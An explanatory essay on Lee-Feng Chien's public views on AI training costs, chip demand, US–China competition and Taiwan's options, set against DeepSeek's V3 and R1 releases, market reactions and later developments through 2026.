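# Lee-Feng Chien on DeepSeek and low-cost Chinese AI models

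## Who Lee-Feng Chien is and what he was responding to

Lee-Feng Chien (簡立峰) is a Taiwanese computer scientist who ran Google's Taiwan office from 2006 to 2020 and now comments often on AI in Taiwanese media. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released the language models DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Both performed close to the leading American models at a much lower stated cost. These results bore on questions Chien had already been discussing in public about what it costs to train a model, who profits from selling the hardware, and what a place the size of Taiwan can build for itself.

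Searches for Chien's name together with DeepSeek found no column, interview or talk from early 2025 in which he discusses the company, though he may well have done so on air or at an event that left no written record. There are a handful of statements by him on the same questions from between 2023 and 2026, but he doesn't name DeepSeek in any of them. Any account of his view of low-cost Chinese models is therefore an inference from what he said about costs, chips and Taiwan more generally.

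### From Chinese language models to Google Taiwan

Chien earned his doctorate at National Taiwan University in 1991 with research on Chinese language models, according to the speaker biography in Taiwan AI Academy's *AI Policy, Taiwan's Choices* (2025). He was a research fellow at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, from 1993 to 2006, and also taught at National Taiwan University for the last five of those years. He then became the first managing director of Google Taiwan and, according to the biography, turned it into Google's largest research and development centre in Asia.

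The language models of Chien's student days were tiny by present standards, but the idea behind them has not changed much. Chien explained it in a 2023 radio interview, transcribed in full in Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI迎來真正「電腦」時代!未來80分才及格,教育要小心「大腦外包」* (2023). A language model finishes a sentence by picking the next word from a huge dictionary. After "the weather today is very", "bad" is a better guess if the earlier text mentioned wind and heavy rain. The model learns this from statistics over large amounts of text rather than from rules written by linguists. Chien added that nobody training such models in the early days expected them to answer questions.

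Chien was responsible for Google's Chinese-language search worldwide. He said in the same interview that a separate version for one language is expensive because it needs its own team. This problem matters a good deal for Taiwan.

After retiring from Google in 2020, Chien joined the boards of AI startups. The biography names Appier, where he is an independent director, and iKala. Appier listed in Japan and became Taiwan's first AI "unicorn", a startup valued at more than a billion dollars. Chien also co-founded a fund that invests in young companies, and he has sat on an economic development committee of Taiwan's cabinet. His board seats give him a commercial interest in AI applications and in cheaper models, which benefit the companies that sell those applications. He has been open about his ties to these companies. In 2023 he told his interviewer that he had helped Appier and iKala expand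 abroad, and that he hoped Taiwan would produce a world-class digital company. The biography lists no position at a chip or server maker.

### What DeepSeek released

Liang Wenfeng, who had made his name in computer-driven trading, founded DeepSeek in July 2023, according to the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model that the site considered comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o. V3 attracted attention for its reported training cost of about $5.6 million.

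Training is the computation that produces a model. Chien illustrated it with a network of points joined by lines, each with an adjustable strength, or weight. Someone gives the network photographs labeled as pandas, dogs and so on, and the weights change until it classifies every example correctly. After enough rounds, it can also classify new pictures. Training on text works in much the same way. Inference is the computation the finished model does each time it answers a question. The developer pays for training up front and again for each new version, while the cost of inference grows with every question users ask.

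Engineers usually measure training in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one hour of use of a GPU, the type of processor that does most AI computation. 鉅亨網 reported that V3 was trained on 2,048 GPUs for 53 days, which comes to about 2.6 million GPU-hours. The investment columnist 洪 gave a similar figure, 2.7 million, for V3's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The same column gave about 30 million for a Llama model of similar size from the American company Meta.

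Part of the saving came from V3's "mixture of experts" design. V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights (Palomar, 2025, *My former PhD student Junxiao Song pushing the limits with DeepSeek*). Large parts of the network are made up of many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them while the rest stay idle. The model can therefore store as much as a very large network while doing the arithmetic of a much smaller one, though all the weights must still be held in memory. Hung Shih-hao (洪士灝), a computer scientist at National Taiwan University, called this design the key to V3 being both big and cheap, in an interview summarised in Taiwan FactCheck Center's *中國AI DeepSeek 便宜又強*.

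R1 followed on 20 January 2025, according to an online essay by Chen. It is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before answering. DeepSeek built it on V3 with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Palomar credits a former student, the DeepSeek researcher Junxiao Song, with the particular method, group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. This takes less computation than older methods, which needed a second network to estimate how good an answer should be.

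The leading model at the time was OpenAI's o1, which, like R1, is a reasoning model. According to Chen's essay, R1 matched or surpassed o1 on tests of mathematics, programming and science. Wu (2025) likewise put DeepSeek's models on par with OpenAI's in *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考*, an article in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin. Wu treated cheap training and inference as a way around the restricted supply of high-end computing power.

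DeepSeek also offered small models that could reason, some of them small enough to run on a personal computer. They were made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Hung compared the smaller model to a pupil who keeps asking a teacher how to solve problems until the pupil can manage alone, at least within some specialised field. He also cautioned that somebody has to build the large model first, and its owner may not allow others to distil it.

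Finally, the models had open weights. DeepSeek published the trained numbers that make up the models, so anyone with suitable hardware could download, run and adapt them. (News reports often call this "open source", but strictly that term would also cover the training code and data.) Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, compared an open model to a LEGO brick that others can build on. Her example was the American company Perplexity, which trained R1 further to remove much of its censorship, including its inability to discuss Tiananmen Square, and released the result as R1-1776. DeepSeek has also released open weights for at least some later models. Willison's *35 posts tagged "deepseek"* lists them for versions of V4 from April and July 2026.

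### Why it drew so much attention

China already had language models, including Baidu's Ernie and ByteDance's Doubao. According to AmCham Taiwan's *Driving AI Sovereignty in the Face of DeepSeek Rivalry* (2025), they were decent at Chinese, mathematics and coding but weaker in English, and few people outside China could access them for testing. Outsiders could download R1 and test its performance themselves, but they had to rely largely on DeepSeek for information about its cost.

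The low cost alarmed investors. If a Chinese company could get this far on so little money despite US export controls on advanced chips, perhaps American companies were buying more chips than they needed. Rai and Purnell (2025), in *What is China's DeepSeek and why is it freaking out the AI world?*, raised that doubt on 27 January, the day Nvidia's shares plunged. Taiwan's stock exchange was closed for the Lunar New Year, so shares there did not react until 3 February, when the chipmaker TSMC fell 5.7% and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn 8.1%, by 洪's figures. Two days later, TrendForce's *DeepSeek's Low-Cost Model Redefines AI Investment, Shaking up the Industry* (2025) described the industry as moving from adding hardware to improving software.

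DeepSeek's Chinese rivals were reacting too. DW's *阿里云推出AI旗舰模型 称超越DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that Alibaba released an update of its Qwen model on the evening of 28 January and claimed that it surpassed DeepSeek-V3.

### What Chien has said, and when

The best-sourced statement is Chien's 2023 interview on *新聞真假掰*, a media-literacy show on Taiwan's National Education Radio, because the transcript quotes him at length. It is dated 3 October 2023, about fourteen months before V3, so its claims about cost and China describe the field before DeepSeek disrupted it. *AI讓我們八十分才算及格!如何面對真正「電腦」時代*, a short article by 吳 and 張, condenses the same interview and adds nothing to the transcript on cost or China.

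*Former Google director sees long-term needs for Taiwan to cultivate large language models*, a March 2023 news report by Lin and Lu, is an earlier and less detailed source. It paraphrases comments Chien made around the time of an internet trade association's meeting.

Chien returned to *新聞真假掰* in the spring of 2025 for episode 188, his appearance on the programme closest in time to DeepSeek's releases. The article on the conversation by 紀 and 張, *1%使用者擁99%資源*, mixes quotation and paraphrase and does not mention DeepSeek. It gives no date, but Chien talks about TSMC's extra $100 billion of investment in the United States, which the company announced in March 2025, and about American tariffs that were still unsettled. The programme's interview about DeepSeek was with Hung, so a remark on the company credited to the show may well be Hung's. Comments from iKala could also be mistaken for Chien's,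 because he sits on its board. Lin, in *DeepSeek's open-source AI breakthrough challenges Meta's strategy*, reports that iKala's co-founder Sega Cheng noted the debate over how many GPUs DeepSeek had really used.

On 9 September 2025 Chien sat on the AI policy panel for which Taiwan AI Academy published his biography, but the event page includes none of his remarks. The latest source is *企業AI賦能與未來人才*, Chien's January 2026 slides for a talk on companies and future talent. The slides are in his own words, but they give only the headings of his arguments, and some of the headings are questions.

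| Date | Source | Whose words | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Lin and Lu, news report | Reporters' paraphrase | Taiwan can hardly compete with the big international AI companies in the short term, but it still needs to develop the technology and the people. |
| October 2023 | Taiwan FactCheck Center, interview transcript | His own | Training a model once takes about 10,000 GPUs and $10 million, and a poor result means starting again. |
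| October 2023 | Same transcript | His own | Only a few large American companies have the ability, resources and people to do it. |
| October 2023 | Same transcript | His own | A shortage of Chinese text, about 2% of what is online, will hold back generative AI in China. |
| October 2023 | Same transcript | His own | While the rest of the world digs for gold in AI, Taiwan sells the shovels. |
| October 2023 | Same transcript | His own | Taiwan must have its own models for law and education, and can make an education model by adapting an existing one. |
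| October 2023 | Same transcript | His own | Large models are shrinking, which will let ordinary countries and companies use them. |
| Spring 2025 | 紀 and 張, article on a radio interview | Writers' paraphrase | Most suppliers for Nvidia's B200 are in Taiwan, and Taiwanese manufacturers would struggle to move entirely to the United States. |
| Spring 2025 | Same article | His own, as quoted | Taiwan can use the pressure of US tariffs to shift gradually from manufacturing to software services. |
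| January 2026 | Chien, slides | His own | A small number of companies in the United States and China dominate AI development. |
| January 2026 | Same slides | His own | American AI needs Taiwan's semiconductors and hardware manufacturing. |
| January 2026 | Same slides | His own, as a question | Can Taiwan do without AI software of its own? |

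## Training costs and the demand for chips

In 2023 Chien was already arguing that Taiwan would make money from AI whether or not it built models of its own. He compared AI to the San Francisco gold rush, in which the people selling shovels made the first fortunes and only a few of the diggers found gold. Behind the image are several claims that he made at different points in his interview with Taiwan FactCheck Center. Put in order, they come to roughly this:

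1. Training a large model takes thousands of AI chips, and almost every new version means training again.
2. Models are getting smaller, so ordinary companies can afford their own. They want their own because they are afraid of leaking data to ChatGPT, and this is why Nvidia sells so many AI servers to companies.
3. Only TSMC can make the chips, and Taiwan has the rest of the supply chain as well.
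4. Taiwan therefore earns money from AI no matter whose models succeed.

DeepSeek's low costs weaken the first claim, because demand for chips might fall if each model needs less computation, but they strengthen the second, that cheaper models bring in new customers for servers. Which effect is larger depends on how much V3 really saved and how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

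The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report calculates the training cost by multiplying the GPU-hours used by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The GPUs were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market.

| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on general text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
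| Training to give useful answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The GPU-hours are a measurement, but the rent is an assumption. At $3 an hour the same work would cost about $8.4 million.

Chien had estimated that one training run took $10 million and 10,000 GPUs, so V3's $5.6 million was not shocking by his standard. It was a little over half his cost estimate, and V3 used a fifth as many GPUs. His estimate was probably low for the biggest American models of the time, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in 2023 that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. The $5.6 million also covers only the successful run and leaves out any failed runs, which Chien had warned about.

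DeepSeek's engineers openly wrote that the figure left out earlier research and "ablation" experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data, as Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek, computing, and a victory for open-source over closed-source* points out. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one part of a design and train again to see how much that part contributed. A new design can require many such experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of answering users' questions, since it is just chip hours multiplied by the rental rate.

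The $5.6 million figure is for V3, though news reports often attributed it to R1. In September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers reported in the journal *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 cost about $294,000, again at $2 per GPU-hour. That excludes the cost of V3 itself, which anyone starting from nothing would also have to pay.

The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis gave a much higher number. Its *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) examined DeepSeek's costs four days after the market fell. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed*, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, a generation that includes the H100 and H800, and had spent $1.6 billion on hardware. An opinion article in Taipei Times (2025) said this was far more than the company had first reported.

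That comparison is a bit unfair to DeepSeek. The 2,048 GPUs it reported were the ones that trained V3, and a company can own many more for research and for serving customers. The $5.6 million is also rent for two months, while the $1.6 billion is the purchase price of a whole fleet. SemiAnalysis's numbers work out at about $32,000 per GPU, so buying those 2,048 chips would have cost around $66 million. If both sets of numbers are right, getting into a position to train V3 cost far more than the run itself.

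Nvidia's sales depend more on the total number of chips a laboratory needs than on the number used in a single training run, and a laboratory that wants to copy DeepSeek also needs chips for failed experiments. DeepSeek did save on the run itself, however. Geopolitechs attributes part of that saving to timing, because pioneers need far more computation than those who follow them, and the computation needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling as methods improve. On this account, somebody was going to build a V3-class model cheaply around then, and the surprise was mostly that DeepSeek did it.

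### Fewer chips, or more use

In late January 2025, people disagreed about how DeepSeek's cheaper models would affect demand for chips. In *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI's trillion-dollar assumption*, Sullivan (2025) described Nvidia investors losing faith in unlimited demand for the most powerful chips. Others expected cheaper models to attract so many users that chip sales would rise. In *DeepSeek leaves ASIC prospects unscathed*, Liu and Li reported that the industry was divided.

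The optimistic view has a long history. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheap steam power. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Greater efficiency doesn't always increase consumption, however.

Suppose a chatbot needs 100 chips to answer a million questions a day. Then a new model is released that needs a tenth of the computation for each answer.

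| Questions a day | Chips needed with the new model |
|---|---|
| 1 million (no growth) | 10 |
| 5 million | 50 |
| 10 million | 100 |
| 20 million | 200 |

Use has to grow tenfold to keep the original 100 chips busy. Even a fivefold increase would halve the number of chips needed. In general, if computation per answer falls by a factor of *k*, chip demand rises only if use grows by more than a factor of *k*. Economists express this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If the price falls in step with the computation and use grows by *k* to the power *e*, the number of chips changes by a factor of *k* to the power (*e* − 1), so chip demand rises, as the optimists expect, only if *e* is greater than 1. With *k* at 10, an elasticity of 0.7 gives the fivefold growth in the table, and 1.3 gives the twentyfold growth.

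A factor of ten is about right for the fall in price, since DeepSeek charged less than a tenth of the usual market price for access to its models, according to the notes to a podcast by the Taiwanese magazine 數位時代. But prices can fall further than costs if a company sells at a loss to win customers, and Patel and colleagues raised the question of subsidised prices. Computation may therefore have fallen by less than the price did, which would make the optimists' condition easier to meet.

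Reasoning models such as R1 make it even easier for growth in use to offset the savings in computation, because they write out their reasoning, which lengthens every answer. If answers become five times as long while each word takes a tenth of the computation, an answer needs half as much computation as before, and use only has to double to make up the difference. The podcast's guest was Wesley Kuo, founder of the cloud company Ubitus. According to the podcast's notes, low-cost models need not hurt demand for GPUs, because more inference could create more business.

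Training is harder to predict, because it depends on what the leading companies think they will gain. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Fortune (2025) that investors were selling because they thought a "fast follower" could capture much of the benefit. If so, spending ten times as much to be at the frontier would not be worth it. Trager added that nobody really knew. Even if chatbot use rose hugely, companies could still stop paying for the most expensive training runs. Itamar Friedman, chief executive of the coding startup Qodo, took the opposite view in the same article. He expected efficiency gains to stall eventually, after which anyone who wanted more work from a model would need more hardware.

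Chien's 2023 argument puts him closer to the optimists, though his reasoning differed from theirs. He was thinking of companies that would buy servers and train models on their own data. The size of that market depends on how many companies do this, and he gave no estimate.

### How the markets reacted

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% and TSMC's US-listed shares by more than 13%, according to 數位時代. Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value. The Nasdaq index fell by 612 points, according to Chin in *AI scare to boost Taipei-US ties*. That evening, Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, doubted that DeepSeek was as dangerous to Nvidia as many people assumed.

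When Taiwan's exchange reopened on 3 February, its main index fell by 831 points, or about 3.5%. The losses were heavier among companies that build AI servers. 鉅亨網 listed falls of 9.8% for both Quanta and Wiwynn and 6.7% for Inventec. ASE, which packages and tests chips, lost 9%. But shares in several makers of personal computers rose, with Acer up 3.9%, Asus 6.9% and MSI 8%.

This split would make sense if investors thought AI was about to move from data centres to ordinary computers. Small distilled models can run on a PC, so low-cost AI might increase laptop sales even if it reduced server sales. *Taiwan poised to capitalize on AI advancements brought by DeepSeek*, by Lee and Hsiao, reports a similar argument from Acer's chief executive, Jason Chen, who predicted that a variety of models would increase demand for devices. Chien had made a similar point in 2023, when he argued that Taiwan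 missed the smartphone because it had been too successful with the PC, and that the "AI PC" was a chance to catch up. A shift away from the biggest servers would therefore not be a pure loss for Taiwan as a whole.

The market also had news of US tariffs to react to that Monday. On Saturday, 1 February, President Trump had signed orders for tariffs of 25% on goods from Mexico and Canada and 10% on goods from China. He had also threatened tariffs on Taiwanese chips during the holiday. Tokyo's stock market had been open throughout the week of the DeepSeek scare, yet the Nikkei index also fell by more than 2% on 3 February, so tariffs probably account for a good part of the general decline in Taipei.

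Tariffs may also account for some of the extra losses among server makers, several of which assemble machines for American customers in Mexico. But they are a poor explanation for the gains at the PC makers Acer and Asus, because much of the world's laptop production is in China, which was also about to face a new tariff. DeepSeek is a more natural explanation for those gains. One day of share prices can't separate the two causes any further, and it only reflects what investors expected.

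### What happened to demand

The first evidence about demand favoured the optimists. On 31 January, Patel and colleagues described soaring prices for the H100. In February, Chen and Shen, in *Taiwan AI supply chain gears up for next boom*, reported a shortage of Nvidia's GPUs and named DeepSeek as one of the causes. But a short-term shortage could reflect companies rushing to try a new model, so it is weak evidence of longer-term demand.

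The biggest buyers did not cut back either. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and Tom's Hardware forecast in 2026 that they would spend $725 billion that year, 77% more. By October, the upper ends of their plans, as Fortune listed them, totalled about $740 billion. Some of this money goes on land, power and cooling for data centres rather than chips, and higher prices can partly explain a rise in spending. Even so, these sums are very hard to reconcile with a collapse in demand for AI hardware.

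Nvidia and TSMC have benefited from the demand for chips. In June 2026 the accounting firm PwC ranked Nvidia first among the world's hundred most valuable companies, according to 鄭's *全球百大企業排名 輝達奪全球市值王、台積電市值翻倍躍居第9* (2026). TSMC rose from twelfth place to ninth, and its value more than doubled in the year to the end of March, according to 中央社's *全球百大企業排名調查 台積電市值翻倍躍居第9名* (2026). That comparison starts two months after the DeepSeek sell-off, so some of the gain may be a recovery from it. TSMC was the only Taiwanese company on the list.

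Share prices reflect investors' hopes, but profits show the same trend. Companies on Taiwan's stock market made NT$3.6 trillion in profit in the first half of 2026, according to 三立新聞網's *半年賺逾10股本4台廠入列！台股登全球4哥* (2026). Four of them earned more than NT$100 per share: Wiwynn, King Slide, Phison and Innodisk. Wiwynn is the server maker that lost almost a tenth of its value on 3 February 2025, and King Slide makes the rails that hold servers in their racks. Phison and Innodisk sell memory and storage products, so they also benefit when memory prices rise. Shieh Chin-ho (謝金河), the publisher whose commentary the article reports, noted that TSMC, ASE and four other technology companies were increasing capital spending in turn.

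Chien was right that selling chips would pay, at least up to the middle of 2026, but it is less clear that he was right about why. He expected sales to spread to ordinary companies training their own models, whereas a large share of the money has come from four very large American companies. Some of what they buy serves ordinary companies that rent computing power, which is close to what he had in mind. But the four are also competing to build the most capable models, and they might have spent just as much if DeepSeek had never existed. The spending figures rule out the prediction that cheap models would soon shrink the market for chips, but they don't establish that cheap models made it grow.

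The gold rush comparison also implies a risk for Taiwan. Most of the diggers in Chien's account found nothing, and people who find no gold eventually stop buying shovels. If the American companies fail to earn back what they are spending, their suppliers will lose sales a little later.

### Servers, margins and system integration

Taiwan's share of this business also depends on where the factories are. In his spring 2025 interview, Chien called the B200 Nvidia's most important server and said that the great majority of its suppliers were in Taiwan. People were worried that TSMC's investment in the United States would lead the industry to leave Taiwan. Chien doubted this because not every supplier has profit margins high enough to manufacture in America, and because the industry's workforce, which he put at several hundred thousand people, is in Taiwan. He added that in 20 years at Google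 he had not seen many companies that could move so fast.

Chien was also fairly relaxed about the factories that do go abroad. During the pandemic TSMC could not send engineers to its plant in Nanjing, so it managed the plant remotely, and by Chien's account the yield of good chips went up. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, described this as keeping the brain in Taiwan. Chien took this to mean that TSMC only needed to keep the software that controls production. The example is encouraging, but managing a plant that is already running is a different problem from building a new supply chain in Arizona or Texas.

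The boom in spending since then shows that customers want servers, but they would want them just as much from a factory in Texas, so it doesn't test the claim about B200 suppliers. Testing it would require yearly figures for where Nvidia's suppliers make their parts. Wiwynn's profits are at best indirect evidence, since a Taiwanese company can earn them from plants in several countries.

Chien returned to the subject of margins on 21 July 2026, at the fiftieth-anniversary forum of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, a think tank. He said some Taiwanese companies had moved beyond pure manufacturing and become system integrators. Unlike a contract manufacturer, which builds a product to somebody else's design, a system integrator is responsible for making a whole installation work. In a data centre, that can include the servers, networking, power and cooling. Chien expected this shift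 to bring higher margins, more service work and a wider network of suppliers, according to 科技新報's *不只台積電，這三家台灣公司市值也進入全球 150 大！* (2026). According to the article's headline, three Taiwanese companies besides TSMC had reached the world's top 150 by market value.

Paul Peng (彭双浪), the chairman of AUO, told the forum that his company had made a similar change, from making display panels to providing "smart" systems for customers, as 陳 (2026) reported in *台經院 50 週年高峰論壇智庫、政府、產業攜手擘劃台灣下一個50經濟藍圖*. Chien spoke more broadly, saying that Taiwan was turning from an "island of engineers" into an "island of international capital" and had to learn to invest its money.

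This is a more ambitious position than the one he took in 2023. A company that only sells hardware does well as long as demand continues, but a system integrator can also earn money by installing and running what it sells. That income would give Taiwanese companies some protection if cheaper models ever reduced the number of chips customers need. It would also weaken one of Chien's reasons for expecting server production to stay in Taiwan, because companies with higher margins could better afford to build in the United States.

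## US–China competition and whether Taiwan can build its own models

In a 2023 interview with Taiwan FactCheck Center, Chien said he expected China to have trouble with generative AI because of a lack of text, not because of chips. American search engines collect pages from all over the world, he said, while China's Baidu collects only pages in Chinese. More than 70% of online text is in English and about 2% is in Chinese, so a Chinese model would have much less to learn from. He still ranked China second, behind the United States. He counted fewer than ten companies in the world with the search technology to gather enough text, most of them in those two countries.

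DeepSeek doesn't fit this forecast well, since it built its models without its own search engine. The argument is flawed because a company in Hangzhou can collect English text too, and anyone can download large archives of the web for free. Chien himself had come close to this point in March 2023. According to Lin and Lu, he thought languages were much the same to a model, which processes them all as tokens, or fragments of text. By January 2026 he was writing that a few companies in the United States and China dominated AI development.

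### What the export controls did

The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. The slower data exchange is a handicap for a mixture-of-experts model, because each piece of text has to travel between chips to reach its experts, and chips sit idle while they wait for data.

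DeepSeek's engineers designed V3 around the slow connections. They sent each piece of text to at most four machines and arranged the work so that chips could calculate and send data at the same time. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* quotes the company's description of the approach, "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". In this case the export controls did push Chinese engineers toward efficiency, because the connections were slow only to satisfy American rules.

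Roachell (2025) went further in *DeepRethink*, concluding that efficient algorithms can compensate for a lack of high-end chips. 許, in *巨龍的新演算法*, an article from the magazine of Taiwan's Investigation Bureau, likewise said that DeepSeek used software improvements to make up for its shortage of computing power. But a company that pays for its own chips has good reason to save computation with or without export controls. TrendForce pointed out that Google's Gemini 1.5 had used similar techniques in early 2024, and Google was under no American restrictions. The controls are probably a better explanation for how V3 moves data between chips than for its low overall cost.

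V3 is also weak evidence of how a Chinese laboratory would manage without Nvidia, because DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia chips. Washington extended the ban to the H800 in October 2023, and the United States Studies Centre's *Here is Australia's opportunity amid the rise of DeepSeek* describes DeepSeek as still short of computing power. Efficiency helps less with such a shortage than it might seem. If an American laboratory has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, but the Chinese laboratory gets three times as much out of each chip, the American lead shrinks from tenfold to a little over threefold. But DeepSeek published its methods, and once the American laboratory adopts them, its lead returns to tenfold.

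### DeepSeek's later models and chips

DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia's H800s but later turned to Huawei's Ascend chips to deploy V4, according to TMTPost's *Deepseek决定自造“芯脏”* (2026). Deployment involves only inference, which is less demanding than training because training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly for weeks. V4 on Ascend is therefore good evidence that China can serve a capable model on its own chips, but much weaker evidence that it can train one on them.

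Software is another obstacle to leaving Nvidia. Chien said in March 2023 that GPUs need a complete set of programming tools to succeed, because developers take a long time to learn new ones. Nvidia has spent many years building its tools. A laboratory that switches to Huawei has to rewrite and retest code that already worked.

On 7 July 2026 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek was developing its own chip. According to TMTPost's account of the report, the project had begun about a year earlier, was still at an early stage and was aimed at inference rather than training. DeepSeek had not commented. DeepSeek would also need a manufacturer for the chip, and US rules restrict what TSMC can make for Chinese AI companies. Chien said in 2023 that only TSMC could manufacture AI chips. That was close to true of the best ones, but Huawei relies largely on the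 Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and Huawei's chips are evidently good enough to run V4.

The models have kept improving. By mid-September 2026 DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash. TMTPost's *DeepSeek“推倒重来”* (2026) described it as faster and more accurate than V4 Flash, and able to work with more than text. Chinese open models had nearly caught up with closed American ones over two years, according to 科技新報's *中國新版「一帶一路」靠開源 AI* (2026), a July article about iKala co-founder Sega Cheng. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, but they trailed the strongest American models by some months.

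TrendForce calculated in February 2025 that access to DeepSeek's R1 cost 3.7% of what OpenAI charged for o1. Both companies have since replaced those models, so the figure can't be applied to V4 and its current American rivals.

A lag of some months matters much less to a Taiwanese company or ministry looking for a model to adapt than to a laboratory that wants to lead.

### Three ways to build a model

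For Taiwan, building its own model could mean training one from scratch to compete with the best in the world, training a modest one from scratch, or adapting an open-weight model.

DeepSeek, sometimes cited as proof that a small player can compete at the top, was small only in headcount. Patel and colleagues put its staff at about 150 in January 2025, and Taiwan could surely find that many good engineers. But the same analysis describes job advertisements that promised unlimited use of tens of thousands of GPUs, reported pay offers above $1.3 million, and data centres that DeepSeek mostly ran itself. Tang made a related point when she compared the famous $6 million to the price of the last brick on a LEGO tower.

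A modest model is far cheaper. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters at work on each token multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Take instead a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text:

(37 billion × 14.8 trillion) ÷ (7 billion × 2 trillion) ≈ 39

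Training the small model would take about a thirty-ninth of V3's computation. V3's pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, so this one would take about 68,000, which would cost about $136,000 at $2 an hour. Around 52 GPUs could finish it in under two months. A less experienced team would need more GPU-hours, and failed runs would add to the cost, but a university could still afford it. However, the model would perform well below R1, and few people would choose to use it.

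Adaptation starts from a model that somebody else has paid to train, but the full R1 still requires many chips. Its 671 billion parameters take up at least 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and an H100 chip holds 80, so storing the model alone takes nine chips. Retraining every parameter by the usual method takes about 16 bytes each, or nearly 11,000 gigabytes, which requires at least 135 chips. Engineers can avoid most of this memory use by training only a small set of added weights or by starting from one of the small distilled versions.

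| | Leading model from nothing | Modest model from nothing | Adapted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more, mostly for hardware | From roughly $100,000 for one small run, plus salaries and failed runs | From a few thousand dollars for a small model to about $1 million for a large one |
| Chips | Tens of thousands | Dozens to hundreds | One for a small model, more than a hundred to retrain all of R1 |
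| Data | Trillions of tokens in many languages | About 2 trillion tokens, most of it not from Taiwan | A much smaller set of local text and example answers |
| People | A hundred or more specialists, at very high pay | A small team with training experience | A few engineers, and experts who can judge the answers |

DeepSeek helped most with adapting existing models. Before R1, nobody outside the leading laboratories had a reasoning model of that quality to start from, and R1's licence allows others to distil it, which removes one of Hung's worries about distillation. The published methods also help anyone who trains a modest model. But DeepSeek arguably made things worse for a newcomer that wants to lead, because a company that spends a fortune and comes third now competes with a model customers can download for free.

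### Whether Chien's view changed

Chien drew much the same distinction in 2023. He described a base model trained on the whole internet, including the swear words, a fine-tuned model trained further on cleaner material, and prompting, which he likened to giving someone a fishing rod instead of a fish. He said Taiwan probably could not build a base model, but could fine-tune or prompt an existing one to make a model for its own schools.

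He wanted such a model for practical reasons. He said a Taiwanese driver who has had an accident needs to know Taiwanese law, and anyone who would rather trust ChatGPT's answer might as well change passports. In education, he worried that English-speaking children would soon have patient AI tutors while Taiwanese children had nothing equivalent. He told a national-security audience that relying on foreign models meant outsourcing the nation's brain.

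Earlier that year he had made a more cautious argument. Lin and Lu report that he saw more long-term than short-term benefit in Taiwan's language models, because existing models already covered Chinese but Taiwan might one day have needs that the big providers could not meet. He also noted that language-processing specialists were relatively scarce.

Chien did see a possible route to large-scale AI for Taiwan through consumer services. He said Taiwanese startups could handle data from tens of millions of people, and that large AI would follow if one of them expanded into Japan and beyond until it could handle data from hundreds of millions. DeepSeek fits this plan poorly, because it became a leading AI developer using money and chips from a trading business, before it had a mass-market product.

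Nothing is on record from the weeks after R1 or from the September 2025 policy panel, so Chien's 2023 views can only be compared with the column he published on 17 October 2026, *AI轉型最大瓶頸是人才*. He wrote that Taiwanese companies are adequate users of AI but are not yet capable of leading or designing it. He compared a company that only uses AI to someone who has bought an air conditioner and installs it very well, which is a real skill but one nobody will pay for. He blamed a shortage of talent, which he traced to an education system that rewards pupils for agreeing with the teacher. He estimated that 20 people in 100 learn quickly, but only one or two in several thousand are truly creative.

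His position on the largest models looks unchanged. In 2023 he said it would be hard for Taiwan to be a prime mover in AI and that its role was to apply the technology, and nothing in the column suggests he has changed his mind. He did change his view of what holds Taiwan back, from data and computing power in 2023 to people and creativity in 2026. He was also less content with the role he had given Taiwan, because using other people's tools well no longer seemed enough to make a business. Cheap open models may be one reason for the shift, since a company that can download a strong model has less excuse for not designing something with it. But he mentions neither DeepSeek nor open models in the column, and he could have reached the same conclusion from three years of watching Taiwanese companies buy AI tools.

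### TAIDE and the plan for a Taiwanese R1

Taiwan started work on its own model well before DeepSeek became famous. In 2023 its National Science and Technology Council promised the groundwork for a "dialogue engine" by the end of the year. The result was TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine. Its first public version, released in April 2024, adapted Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and later versions have also started from American open models. TAIDE supports Chien's advice to adapt an existing model and shows that Taiwan could do so nine months before R1.

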